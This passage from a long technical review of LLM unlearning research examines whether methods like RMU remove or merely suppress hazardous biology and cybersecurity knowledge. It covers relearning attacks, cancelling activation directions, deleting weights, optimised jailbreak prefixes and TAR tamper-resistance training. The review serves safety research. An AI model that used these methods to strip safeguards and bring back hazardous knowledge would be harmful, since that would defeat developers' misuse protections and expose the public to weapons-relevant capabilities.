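so the weights must still carry at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the answer. The figure is a minimum because a better attacker might extract more. An attacker who is right 50% of the time has extracted nothing, but this doesn't show that the weights are empty. A successful attack proves that knowledge remains, while a failed one may only mean that the attack was weak.

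An attacker who is right 10% of the time has found 0.53 bits, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, because anyone can reverse the guesses. So a model that reliably gives the wrong year has not lost the fact.

Removal is a demanding standard, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require it. Weights that held a well-encrypted copy of a fact would fail the standard even if nobody could ever read the copy. They still aim for removal because it is hard to show directly that a model will resist every jailbreak, and past tests have overestimated resistance.

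The definition also applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. A model can use general knowledge of history to rule out most founding dates for the WHO, even after unlearning the correct one. The definition doesn't work well for skills such as programming either, because they are hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Earlier tests measured how quickly a model relearned knowledge that had supposedly been removed. If the knowledge came back after a few training steps, it was probably still there. But researchers had no good baseline, because they didn't know how fast a model that had lost the knowledge would relearn it. A method that slows fine-tuning could also make suppressed knowledge look removed.

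Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. They made the model unlearn all the facts, then retrained it on one group, T, and tested it on the rest, V. Since T contains nothing about the facts in V, a model that had lost those facts should still have to guess. If unlearning only made the model fail on questions of this type, retraining it on some of them may restore its answers to the others.

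Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Deeb and Roger retrained on four parts (628 questions) and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test part and averaged the results. Each average covers 314 test answers, so sampling error could shift it by up to about 5.5 percentage points.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
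| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, sorted into ten categories that share little information | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, to exclude those that overlap or test skill. Their filter was so strict that most of the questions it removed were not really duplicates.

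The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and fine-tuning the model on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. The main results come from settings that reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5% on the material it was supposed to keep.

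They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format might raise its score too.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. Deeb and Roger conclude that most of the information was still in the weights.

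The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scores 60%, a model with no knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% means a score of 52.8%. After the correction for guessing, the unlearned model would know 37% of the answers and the original 47%, so about four-fifths of the knowledge would have returned, and some of the rest may really have been removed.

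Two further experiments support this result. RMU might have failed to remove the facts only because its strength was limited to protect other abilities. Deeb and Roger therefore made RMU stronger on the Years dataset, until accuracy on the material the model was meant to retain had dropped to 25%. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the dates. They also ran their test on the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the finding doesn't depend on their own RMU setup.

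They also checked that the test can detect suppressed knowledge, using a model they knew still contained it. They first taught the model the random birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, until it got 98% right. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays while allowing only the second half to change, so the first half still held them. The unlearning also had to preserve the birthdays of other invented people, so the model had to fail on particular individuals rather than on birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

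The test could still miss suppressed knowledge. If unlearning blocked each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not restore the facts in V. A high recovery rate is therefore stronger evidence of suppression than a low rate is of removal.

### Facts learned by fine-tuning

The Random Birthdays results were different. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. This is close to what one would expect if the birthdays were gone, because a model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% when Deeb and Roger gave it the same retraining.

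They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and that later training can easily reverse the change. During pretraining, a model may see a fact in many documents and wordings. But the model learned the birthdays in one brief round of extra training, which another brief round might cancel.

Two other results count against a different explanation, that training on some random birthdays can't recover the others because they have nothing in common. Relearning recovered the exact years of historical events, which are almost as unrelated to each other. It also recovered the birthdays in the model that Deeb and Roger had built to suppress them.

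The difference appeared in only one dataset, and only after a correction. In an earlier version of the paper, Deeb and Roger could recover the birthdays too by retraining. A reviewer's question led them to notice that a few names appeared more than once with different dates. After they removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the information that the two methods targeted. It isn't clear why a few duplicates had such a large effect.

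If the difference is real, it affects unlearning benchmarks in which researchers teach a model invented facts and then try to erase them. Researchers often use this design because it gives them full control over what the model knows, but it may make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining. WMDP avoids this problem because models learn the answers in pretraining.

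### Relearning from loosely related text

Deeb and Roger's attacker already has several hundred of the unlearned facts. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker with far less information, who fine-tunes the model on a small amount of public text about the general subject.

The researchers started with 15 WMDP questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer, looked for public articles on related topics, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure the resulting text contained no direct answer to any test question. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on this text and gave it 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. Another language model graded its replies from 1 to 10.

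The table shows results for Zephyr-7B when Hu and colleagues used LoRA for the unlearning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the forget set less well, and negative preference optimisation is a gentler version of it.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning |
|---|---|---|
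| None (original model) | 5.92 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 1.00 | 5.08 |

The grades don't distinguish well between knowledge and fluency, so the dramatic recovery may partly reflect better writing. Models unlearned with gradient ascent tend to write gibberish, which gets the lowest grades. Training such a model on a few well-written paragraphs might be enough to make it write sentences again, and a grader could reward a fluent, relevant reply that is factually wrong. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the original model got 8 out of 10 for a reply that began by saying it couldn't do what the prompt asked.

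These results also don't apply directly to RMU. When Hu and colleagues tried relearning on an RMU model, they easily restored its multiple-choice answers but could not effectively get it to complete sentences with the lost knowledge.

Their experiments outside WMDP are better evidence that knowledge can survive unlearning. In one, they made a model unlearn Harry Potter and then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model could then name Hermione Granger again. The attack worked more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often as the unlearning went further.

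The most controlled experiment used lists of first names. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to memorise the lists, in which "Mark" followed "Anthony" several times. They then made the model unlearn lists of male names until it never produced the pair. For relearning, they used only the beginning of each list, up to and including "Anthony", and no example contained "Mark". The model began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again, and did so more often if the pair had been common in the original lists.

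| Times the pair appeared in the original lists | Model produced the pair after the longest relearning |
|---|---|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

The relearning text couldn't have taught the model which name came next, so the link must have survived in the weights. Hu and colleagues argue that these unlearning methods make each word of a text less likely without breaking the associations between words, so once the model produces the first word again, it also produces the second.

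They also varied the relearning text. Lists of women's names, which never mention Anthony, brought the pair back 20% of the time, and gibberish did so 9% of the time. Hu and colleagues conclude that related text works better. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) disputes how much the topic matters and identifies shared sentence structure as the main cause. In its experiments, varying the sentence structure of the forget set consistently reduced this kind of relearning. If structure matters more than topic, the relearning text probably supplies little information about the subject, which makes suppression the more likely explanation. Other researchers had already recovered knowledge from RMU models in 2024, either by training on unrelated text or without any training.

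### The case that these tests are inconclusive

*Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) challenges the growing belief that unlearning is shallow. Each of its three criticisms applies to some of the work on WMDP.

Some relearning tests add substantial new information to the model, so they reteach the knowledge they are meant to check for. Leaving out direct answers doesn't fully solve this, because a capable model can combine background facts from the text with what it still knows to work out answers the text doesn't contain. The larger and more relevant the relearning set, the more of the recovery might be ordinary learning.

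They also found that results vary significantly from one task to another. In Hu and colleagues' work on RMU, a researcher who used only multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the knowledge was still there, while one who used only sentence completion might have concluded that it was gone.

Their third criticism is that many evaluations rely on spurious correlations. WMDP has a well-known one, since always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. Retraining on several hundred WMDP questions could teach a model this rule, and the model would then score well above chance on the held-out questions even if it had lost every fact and no two questions shared any information about biology. Deeb and Roger made the facts independent, but the questions can still share a spurious pattern like this one.

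Feng and colleagues conclude that current tests may overstate the success of unlearning in some cases and understate it in others. They propose that evaluators inject as little information as possible and account for the task the model will perform.

### Which results hold up

The first criticism applies most strongly to Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning test, because the forget set it trains on is full of relevant information. The test shows that RMU doesn't protect an open-weight model from someone with the right texts, but it can't tell us what was in the weights before fine-tuning.

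Hu and colleagues' WMDP scores are also doubtful, though mainly because of the grading. Their experiment with names is much more convincing, since the relearning text neither contained the answer nor hinted at it. However, that experiment used lists that a model memorised during fine-tuning, and hazardous knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

Deeb and Roger's result on WMDP is weaker than it first appears because they didn't test for shortcuts. They could have given the same retraining to a model that had never learned the WMDP facts, but they ran this kind of control only for the birthdays. The recovery rate doesn't correct for shortcuts. If a model without the facts learned to pick the longest option and scored 46%, its recovery rate would be 77% if the original model scored 60%, and 88% if the original scored 52%. This rule is known to work only for the biology questions,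 and nobody has shown that retraining teaches it, but it could account for much of the recovery.

This explanation can't account for the results on the Years dataset, where every option is a year and all the options have the same length. There may be subtler clues, such as the right year tending to fall between the wrong ones, which would make the middle options better guesses. But it is hard to see how such clues could produce nearly the same accuracy as knowing the dates. The recovery rate on Years was also at least 88%, with RMU among the methods tested. This is good evidence that RMU leaves facts from pretraining in the weights, though these facts are about history, not weapons.

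### Relearning from 50 documents

A more recent experiment gives better evidence on WMDP itself. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (September 2026), Ataee and Triantafillou applied eleven unlearning methods to four models, then fine-tuned each resulting model on 50 documents from the forget set. They used the same small budget each time so they could compare the methods.

The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy before and after relearning. The general column covers all MMLU subjects except virology, college biology and computer security. The ATU method left this model almost unchanged.

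| Unlearning method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| ATU | 69.8% → 70.5% | 44.1% → 44.0% | 65.7% → 66.5% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% → 68.7% | 25.6% → 44.2% | 61.4% → 64.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |

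After training on 50 documents from the forget set, the RMU model regained the answers to about 465 biology questions and 360 cybersecurity questions. The documents may contain some of these answers, which is also a weakness of Li and colleagues' test. But to teach the model all of them, each document would have had to supply more than 16 answers on average.

The ATU model went through the same fine-tuning and gained less than one point in biology, even though it had started with about 30% of the biology questions wrong. If the documents had contained many of the answers, it should have learned to answer some of those questions too. The RMU model also stopped within half a point of the original model's score in both subjects. We would expect such a close match if fine-tuning had uncovered old knowledge, but it would be an odd coincidence if the model had learned the material afresh.

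The longest-option rule is an unlikely explanation as well, since the model relearned from documents and not from multiple-choice questions.

Ataee and Triantafillou's use of LoRA for RMU probably made recovery easier. LoRA leaves the original weights intact and adds new ones throughout the model, whereas Li and colleagues changed the weights of three layers directly. Hu and colleagues had found that unlearning with LoRA is particularly easy to reverse. Deeb and Roger's test of the released Zephyr model didn't have this limitation, and it also recovered most of the lost accuracy. The two experiments have different weaknesses but similar results, so it is very likely that RMU mostly suppresses the knowledge WMDP tests.

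### Broken models and repaired ones

Gradient ascent reduced the model's general accuracy to 26.8%, barely above chance. Relearning on 50 documents recovered nothing because the model had lost most of its general ability, and so few documents could not restore it. This is why gradient ascent appears to resist relearning best in the table.

Recovery can also be low because unlearning had no effect. At the settings Ataee and Triantafillou used, RMU left the much larger Qwen3-32B with 83.0% accuracy in biology, slightly above its original score. Relearning changed its average WMDP score by only 0.1 points. A recovery figure therefore means little without the scores from before and after unlearning on both hazardous and general questions.

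TRIAGE is meant to help tell these cases apart by looking inside the model. For each weight θᵢ, it estimates how strongly the model's error in predicting a set of texts depends on that weight:

Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂ loss / ∂θᵢ)²

It then measures how much the whole pattern of F values changes during unlearning. Ataee and Triantafillou do this for hazardous texts, harmless texts from the same fields, and Wikipedia. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMU changed the pattern by 7.1% on the hazardous texts, 6.0% on the harmless texts from the same fields, and 0.2% on Wikipedia. RMU affected ordinary biology and computing almost as much as the hazardous material, which fits the losses in virology and computer security that Li and colleagues reported. Gradient ascent changed the pattern most on Wikipedia, by 15.3%, a sign of general damage.

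These figures describe where unlearning changed the model. Ataee and Triantafillou say the figures don't show whether knowledge is gone, because either removing a fact or suppressing it could produce a large change.

Gradient ascent also wrecked Zephyr-7B, leaving it with 26.3% accuracy on general questions and an average of 24.5% on the two WMDP subjects. But here relearning raised the WMDP average to 41.0%, recovering a little over half of what the model had lost. Fine-tuning most likely repaired the model's general ability to read and answer questions, which brought back many of the WMDP answers. Gradient ascent had disrupted nearly everything, so this recovery would not mean that it had singled out hazardous knowledge and suppressed it. Still, much of that knowledge had probably survived, because 50 documents could hardly have taught the model so many answers.

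## Why RMU can be undone without teaching the model anything

In a relearning test, a model may recover lost facts because the new training text contains them. That doubt largely disappears if the knowledge returns after a change that supplies nothing about the subject, such as training on an unrelated web page or removing some of the model's weights. A model can't learn hundreds of facts about viruses from either change, so if it can answer the questions again, its weights must have contained the answers all along.

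This argument works only if the change gives the model no new information and the higher score comes from knowledge rather than from practice with the test. Several experiments on RMU come close to meeting both conditions.

### Cancelling the noise

In July 2024, two researchers in ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, an AI safety training program, spent a few days examining the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They compared its activations on hazardous prompts with those of the original model. The activations began to differ sharply where RMU targets the network, and the unlearned model's activation vectors suddenly became much longer there. The researchers concluded that RMU mostly works by adding a large "junk" vector when the text is hazardous and doing nothing otherwise. They found one such vector for biology and another for cybersecurity.

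They estimated these vectors from the average difference between the two models' activations, then prevented the unlearned model from adding anything in those directions. The model went back to writing fluent English on hazardous topics, and its WMDP accuracy closed about 71% of the gap to the original model in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. In biology, accuracy rose from 31% after RMU to about 54%, compared with 64% before RMU.

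The two-dimensional example used earlier to explain RMU shows why cancelling a vector can bring information back. There, u was (0.6, 0.8) and a hazardous token had the activation (1, 0). If the model adds the long vector (3.9, 5.2), the activation becomes (4.9, 5.2). Its component along u is

4.9 × 0.6 + 5.2 × 0.8 = 7.1

and subtracting that component leaves

(4.9, 5.2) − 7.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

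Doing the same to the original activation, (1, 0), also gives (0.64, −0.48). This step therefore removes the noise and loses only the part of the original activation that pointed along u. That part is one of two dimensions here, but only one of 4,096 in Zephyr-7B.

If training had reached its goal, every hazardous token would have exactly the activation (3.9, 5.2), and cancelling the noise would leave (0, 0), with nothing to recover. The large recovery suggests that training stopped well short of this and that much of the original activation remained under the noise.

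### A deeper part?

The researchers divided RMU's effect into a shallow part, which disappears when the noise is removed, and a deeper part, which explains why the repaired model still scored below the original. For example, when asked about influenza, the original model gave a specific answer, the RMU model printed almost nothing but line breaks, and the repaired model wrote fluently that no such thing was known.

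Their guess about the deeper part is based on how RMU edits the model. An MLP contains many neurons, each of which responds to certain patterns in the activations by adding its own vector. RMU's code changes the vectors the neurons add but not the patterns they respond to. Neurons that respond to hazardous text would therefore add junk in place of whatever useful information they used to add, and blocking the junk wouldn't bring that information back.

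If this is right, RMU does destroy some knowledge, or at least some of the mechanisms for using it. The researchers' preliminary experiments to check this were inconclusive, and they presented the analysis as an informal note.

### Full recovery with layer-specific directions

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested the same released model much more thoroughly. They counted unlearning as a failure if anyone could recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that contains little or no information about the unlearned subject.

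They also trained two other versions of Zephyr-7B for comparison, one with negative preference optimisation (NPO) and the other with ordinary refusal training on only the hazardous topics. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

| Intervention | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on ten texts from outside the forget set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
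| Cancelling a separate direction at each layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding a specially optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

Cancelling a separate direction at each layer brought the RMU model's biology accuracy back to 64.7%, essentially the same as the original model's, which was four questions lower. In cybersecurity, it raised accuracy from 27.7% to 41.6%, recovering about 93% of the drop from the original 42.6%. Cancelling the directions only at the three layers that RMU changes was enough to recover all the biology knowledge.

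The knowledge that the July 2024 analysis couldn't recover came back once the researchers allowed the direction to differ between layers. RMU had therefore probably hidden most of it under noise that a single vector couldn't cancel, rather than removing it.

Łucki and colleagues used the original model to find these directions, but this can hardly have transferred much of its knowledge to the RMU model. The directions are averages over many questions and stay the same for every test question, so they can't indicate that the answer is B on one question and D on the next. Łucki and colleagues also estimated directions without the original model, by comparing the RMU model's activations on hazardous and harmless prompts. Using these directions still raised the RMU model's biology score to 54.6%, although its accuracy on MMLU fell by about three points.

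Clues in the answer options can't explain all of the recovery either. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% in biology, well below the recovered 64.7%, and cancelling directions gives the model no practice in choosing options.

Deleting weights can also remove an obstacle to recalling hazardous knowledge, without adding any facts about biology to the model. Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered for the hazardous material but not for general knowledge. In the RMU model, 0.9% of the weights were responsible for most of the damage, and setting them to zero raised accuracy by 24 points.

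### Ten harmless texts

The fine-tuning result is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who releases a model, because an attacker can fine-tune it without studying its internals. The ten texts came from a collection of ordinary biology papers that Li and colleagues had assembled as a retain set but did not use. Łucki and colleagues call this data unrelated, but although it is unrelated to the hazardous facts, it is still biology.

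The ten biology papers probably did not teach the model the answers. Accuracy rose by 31.7 points, or about 400 of the 1,273 questions, so each paper would have had to supply about 40 answers, even though the collection was meant to exclude the relevant material. The RMU model also trained on plain text rather than multiple-choice questions, so it could not have learned test-taking tricks.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* reports fine-tuning the released RMU model on general web text, which is further from the subject. The model's biology score rose from 14.6% to 65.7%, compared with 66.3% for the original model. Its cybersecurity score rose from 10.6% to 41.1%, compared with 42.0%. The starting scores are below chance because this test counted a failure to answer as wrong. In most of the study's experiments, scores recovered completely after a tenth of the fine-tuning. It would be strange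 if the web text, which presumably contains some biology and computer security, had taught the model almost exactly as much as it had known before.

Deeb and Roger reached the same conclusion by retraining on other questions of the same kind, whereas this training data contained no test questions.

### RMU against refusal training

RMU was the easiest of the three methods to undo in all but one of Łucki and colleagues' tests, even though unlearning is meant to be more robust than refusal training. The exception was a technique that translates the activations at each intermediate layer into the model's vocabulary to see which answer they favour. In the original model, the right answers became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. After RMU, the technique's accuracy stayed near chance throughout, whereas it still recovered 48.2% of the right answers from the refusal-trained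 model.

That advantage is real, but it protects only against someone who reads the activations without changing anything. Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed for the same reason.

The table makes the comparison look fairer to RMU than it is. RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by only one point, while NPO lowered it by six and refusal training by more than eight. Some of the accuracy those two models didn't recover may therefore reflect general damage. Łucki and colleagues also turned the texts in the ten-text test into multiple-choice questions for those two models, but not for RMU. They see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, but in Ataee and Triantafillou's later test on Llama 3.1 8B, 50 documents from the forget set undid NPO as completely as they undid RMU.

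A model that recovers its score also isn't always a useful assistant. Some prefixes let the RMU model hold a conversation again, but its replies on hazardous topics were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that restored the most accuracy didn't necessarily restore fluent writing.

### Why Wikipedia text didn't work

One result seems to conflict with all this. In their 2026 work on replacing RMU's random target, Dang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge, though fine-tuning on general biology texts did.

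The experiments with Wikipedia articles tested relatives of RMU rather than RMU itself, but this probably doesn't explain why the articles failed to bring out the model's knowledge. The closest relative trains the model to add a long random vector to its original activations, which is roughly what RMU does in practice. Cancelling directions in this model raised its biology score from 26.8% to 62.8%, so the knowledge was still there.

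A more likely explanation is that Wikipedia text was also the retain set. RMU had already trained the model to keep its activations on such text unchanged, so Wikipedia articles rarely trigger the noise, and fine-tuning on them does little to remove it. When a text does trigger the noise, the model predicts badly, and the quickest way for training to reduce those errors is to weaken the noise. If so, fine-tuning on a text can undo RMU even if the text contains none of the lost facts, as long as it triggers the noise.

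Another experiment by Dang and colleagues fits this explanation well. They fine-tuned the same model on five texts from the cybersecurity forget set and then tested it on biology.

| Fine-tuning data | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 25.3% |
| Five biology texts | 59.0% | 33.6% |
| Five cybersecurity texts | 58.1% | 42.3% |
| (original model) | 63.9% | 43.3% |

Training on the cybersecurity texts restored the model's biology accuracy almost as well as training on the biology texts did. GitHub pages about hacking teach no virology, but they trigger the noise that RMU trained into the model. The effect was weaker in the other direction, with biology texts recovering less than half of the lost cybersecurity accuracy.

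The explanation also fits the other studies. General biology papers probably trigger some noise, because RMU badly damages the model's performance on ordinary virology. Web text seems to trigger some too, since the released RMU model predicted it slightly worse than the original model did. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for instance by measuring how much noise each text triggers before using it for fine-tuning.

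Similar sentence structure, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies as the main cause of such recoveries, may also contribute. The paper re-examines an earlier benchmark on Harry Potter, in which text with little relevance to the books restored the lost knowledge about as well as highly relevant text. The two kinds of text were also about equally similar to the target material in sentence structure. Wikipedia articles may be less similar to the target material than research papers are. But GitHub pages don't read like virology papers either, so similar structure is unlikely to be the full explanation.

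Dang and colleagues' results also show the risk of relying on a single test. When they used a direction for truthfulness as the target, five biology texts failed to restore accuracy, which fell from 29.7% to 25.3%. Someone who ran only that test might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but cancelling directions in the same model brought accuracy back to 62.8%.

### The closed-model defence

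Before these studies appeared, Li and colleagues had already excluded fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, because RMU is meant for closed models, where outsiders never get the weights. If a customer's fine-tuning brings hazardous knowledge back, the provider can apply unlearning again before serving the model.

One of the developers gave a similar reply to the July 2024 analysis. The team had mainly been thinking of customers who fine-tune through an API, so it had tried to extract the knowledge only with linear probes and the automated jailbreak search. The developer welcomed tests against a broader range of attackers. Another developer pointed out that the paper itself had shown that RMU is vulnerable to attackers with access to the weights.

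The defence assumes that outsiders can't change the weights or activations, which is true of a closed model unless someone steals or leaks it. This assumption rules out the interventions that recovered the most knowledge, which were cancelling directions, deleting weights and fine-tuning in private.

It also assumes that the provider can repeat the unlearning after every customer's fine-tuning. This takes little computing power, at least for small models. In the experiments for *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, RMU took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Quality control would be harder. Results varied a lot between checkpoints (saved stages of the same training run), and finding good settings took about ten runs for each combination of model, method and dataset. A provider would need to automate this and test every customer's copy.

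The provider also couldn't limit the procedure to suspicious customers, because fine-tuning on general web text can restore the knowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions might restore it by accident. But a second round of RMU could also remove some of the virology that customers in biology had just paid to add.

Finally, the defence assumes that prompts alone can't undo RMU. Ordinary prompting tricks, such as translating questions or including solved examples, have left RMU models far below their original accuracy. The optimised prefix is a greater threat because, although Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find it, anyone can type it into a chat window, and a single prefix worked across the whole set of biology questions. It kept the model from detecting the hazardous topic. Łucki and colleagues also warn that the standard jailbreak search, which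 Li and colleagues had used, can make noise-based unlearning look safer than it is.

An attacker on a closed model would have to develop such a prompt on another model and hope that it carries over. Limited evidence suggests it can. Łucki and colleagues reworded questions to avoid setting off the RMU model's noise, and the reworded questions also drew more knowledge out of the NPO and refusal-trained models. But all three were versions of Zephyr-7B, and carrying a prompt over to an unrelated model is harder. The prefix attack isn't reliable either. Against the relative of RMU that adds a random vector, Dang and colleagues raised biology accuracy only from 26.8% to 30.1%.

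So the defence is reasonably sound as a claim about what outsiders can do to a closed model. But it doesn't justify the claim that unlearning protects even a jailbroken model, because the model still has most of the knowledge after RMU, and a prompt that gets past the noise can elicit it. RMU therefore adds another barrier between the user and the knowledge, as refusal training does.

Li and colleagues claim that RMU has a smaller benefit for open models, protecting them against misuse as released. That protection is weak if fine-tuning on ten harmless papers can undo it. People who fine-tune the model for ordinary purposes may also undo it without noticing, and then share the resulting model.

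### Unlearning or circuit breaking?

The developer who replied to the July 2024 analysis also wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning, and thought "circuit breaking" might describe it better. Andy Zou, one of RMU's developers, and colleagues had introduced that name in June 2024, when they extended the approach to a wider range of harms. They chose it because the method interrupts the activations behind harmful output.

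This explanation fits the evidence well. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as close to an on-off switch that is very sensitive to keywords and, once it detects a hazardous concept, distorts the activations for every later token.

Łucki and colleagues' criterion for what counts as unlearning supports the new label. They exclude Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, even though it gets better results on WMDP than RMU, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. That method uses a separate detector to spot hazardous prompts and corrupts them before the model reads them. RMU does much the same thing with a detector inside the model. It changes some weights, but mainly to build the detector and produce the noise.

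One researcher on the July 2024 analysis saw circuit breaking as closer to unlearning than to refusal. On this view, circuit breaking interferes with the model's ability to answer, while refusal depends on the model classifying a request as harmful. A jailbreak can change that classification and leave the ability intact. This distinction is less convincing for RMU because the optimised prefix works by preventing the model from recognising the topic, much as a jailbreak prevents it from classifying a request as harmful.

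Whether RMU is called unlearning or a circuit breaker affects how developers should test it. Unlearning succeeds if the weights no longer carry the knowledge, and RMU fails that test. A circuit breaker succeeds if it activates on hazardous requests and leaves other requests alone. By that standard, RMU's low WMDP scores are a real achievement, and its main faults are that some prompts prevent it from activating and that virology students' harmless questions can activate it.

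## Tamper-resistance: making safeguards survive retraining

A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it keeps working after someone deliberately changes the model's weights. RMU isn't tamper-resistant, since fine-tuning on ten harmless biology papers restores most of the knowledge it suppresses. This weakness matters most for open-weight models. Since 2024, several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining.

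The best-known attempt to make safeguards survive retraining is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Many of its developers had also worked on WMDP and RMU, and TAR addresses the weakness they had acknowledged in RMU.

### Resistance up to a budget

No safeguard can stop an attacker with unlimited resources, because they could train a new model from scratch instead of modifying the published one. A claim of tamper-resistance is therefore meaningful only if it specifies how much training the attacker can do and which data and tools they have.

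Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an attacker who has full access to the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning, where each step updates the weights once on a batch of texts. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores as safe after a broad range of strong attacks within that limit. The model must also stay useful, because a developer could resist every attack by overwriting the weights with noise.

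They reason that an attacker willing to spend a large share of the original training cost could simply train a model without safeguards. That is true, but 500 steps on a model with 8 billion weights is a tiny fraction of that cost, and even 50,000 steps would cost far less than training a model from scratch. The argument puts an upper limit on the budget worth defending against, but it doesn't show that 500 steps is enough.

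Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know what the rating covers and don't take it to mean that the safe is impossible to open. Qi and colleagues want developers to state equally clearly which attacks a model can withstand.

Tamper-resistance is different from removal, which depends only on whether the weights still contain the knowledge. A model could keep all its hazardous knowledge and still be tamper-resistant, if every kind of retraining an attacker could afford broke the model before the knowledge became accessible again. A model that never had the knowledge, for instance because its developer filtered the training data, may still learn it easily if an attacker trains it on the right texts.

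### How TAR trains a model

TAR starts by adding a safeguard that doesn't need to resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, this is Random Mapping, which resembles RMU but works at every layer and gives each vocabulary token its own random vector. Next-token training on harmless text protects the model's other abilities.

The main phase consists of 750 rounds. In each one, the program attacks a copy of the model and then adjusts the original so that the same kind of attack would work less well:

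1. The program fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. In biology, it chooses from six simulated attacks that differ in their texts and the size of their steps.
2. It calculates a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy, using hazardous texts that the simulated attacker didn't train on. This loss is low if the copy still can't predict them.
3. It calculates a retain loss on the original model, using harmless text. The retain loss is the usual next-token error plus the squared distance between the model's activations and those of a frozen reference copy.
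4. It multiplies the tamper-resistance loss by a weight λ, adds the retain loss, and changes the original model's weights slightly to reduce the total. It then discards the attacked copy.

In symbols:

total loss = λ × average tamper-resistance loss after an attack + retain loss

An attacker can stop at any point, so the model should resist short attacks as well as long ones. Simulating each length separately would take too much compute. The program instead simulates one 64-step attack, samples the weights at regular intervals, and treats each sample as the result of a shorter attack. Sampling every four steps gives 16 examples per attack.

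### Avoiding a derivative through the attack

To improve the starting weights, the program has to work out how changing them would affect the loss after the attack. Let θ be the starting weights and d(θ) the total change that the attack makes to them, so the attacked weights are θ + d(θ). If θ were a single number, the chain rule would give

derivative of the loss = L′(θ + d(θ)) × (1 + d′(θ))

The first factor is easy to calculate because it is the ordinary training gradient on the attacked copy. The second contains d′(θ), which measures how the attack would change if it started from slightly different weights. In a model with 8 billion weights, d′(θ) is a table with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, and calculating its effect requires working back through all 64 steps.

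TAR treats d(θ) as a constant, so d′(θ) is zero and the second factor is 1. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies that gradient directly to the starting weights.

This shortcut comes from meta-learning, where researchers use it to find starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. TAR adapts it to find weights that make dangerous material slow to learn. The approximation ignores how the starting weights affect the course of the attack, which is what the defender wants to control, and its main justification is that it worked in practice.

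### Why maximising the attacker's loss failed

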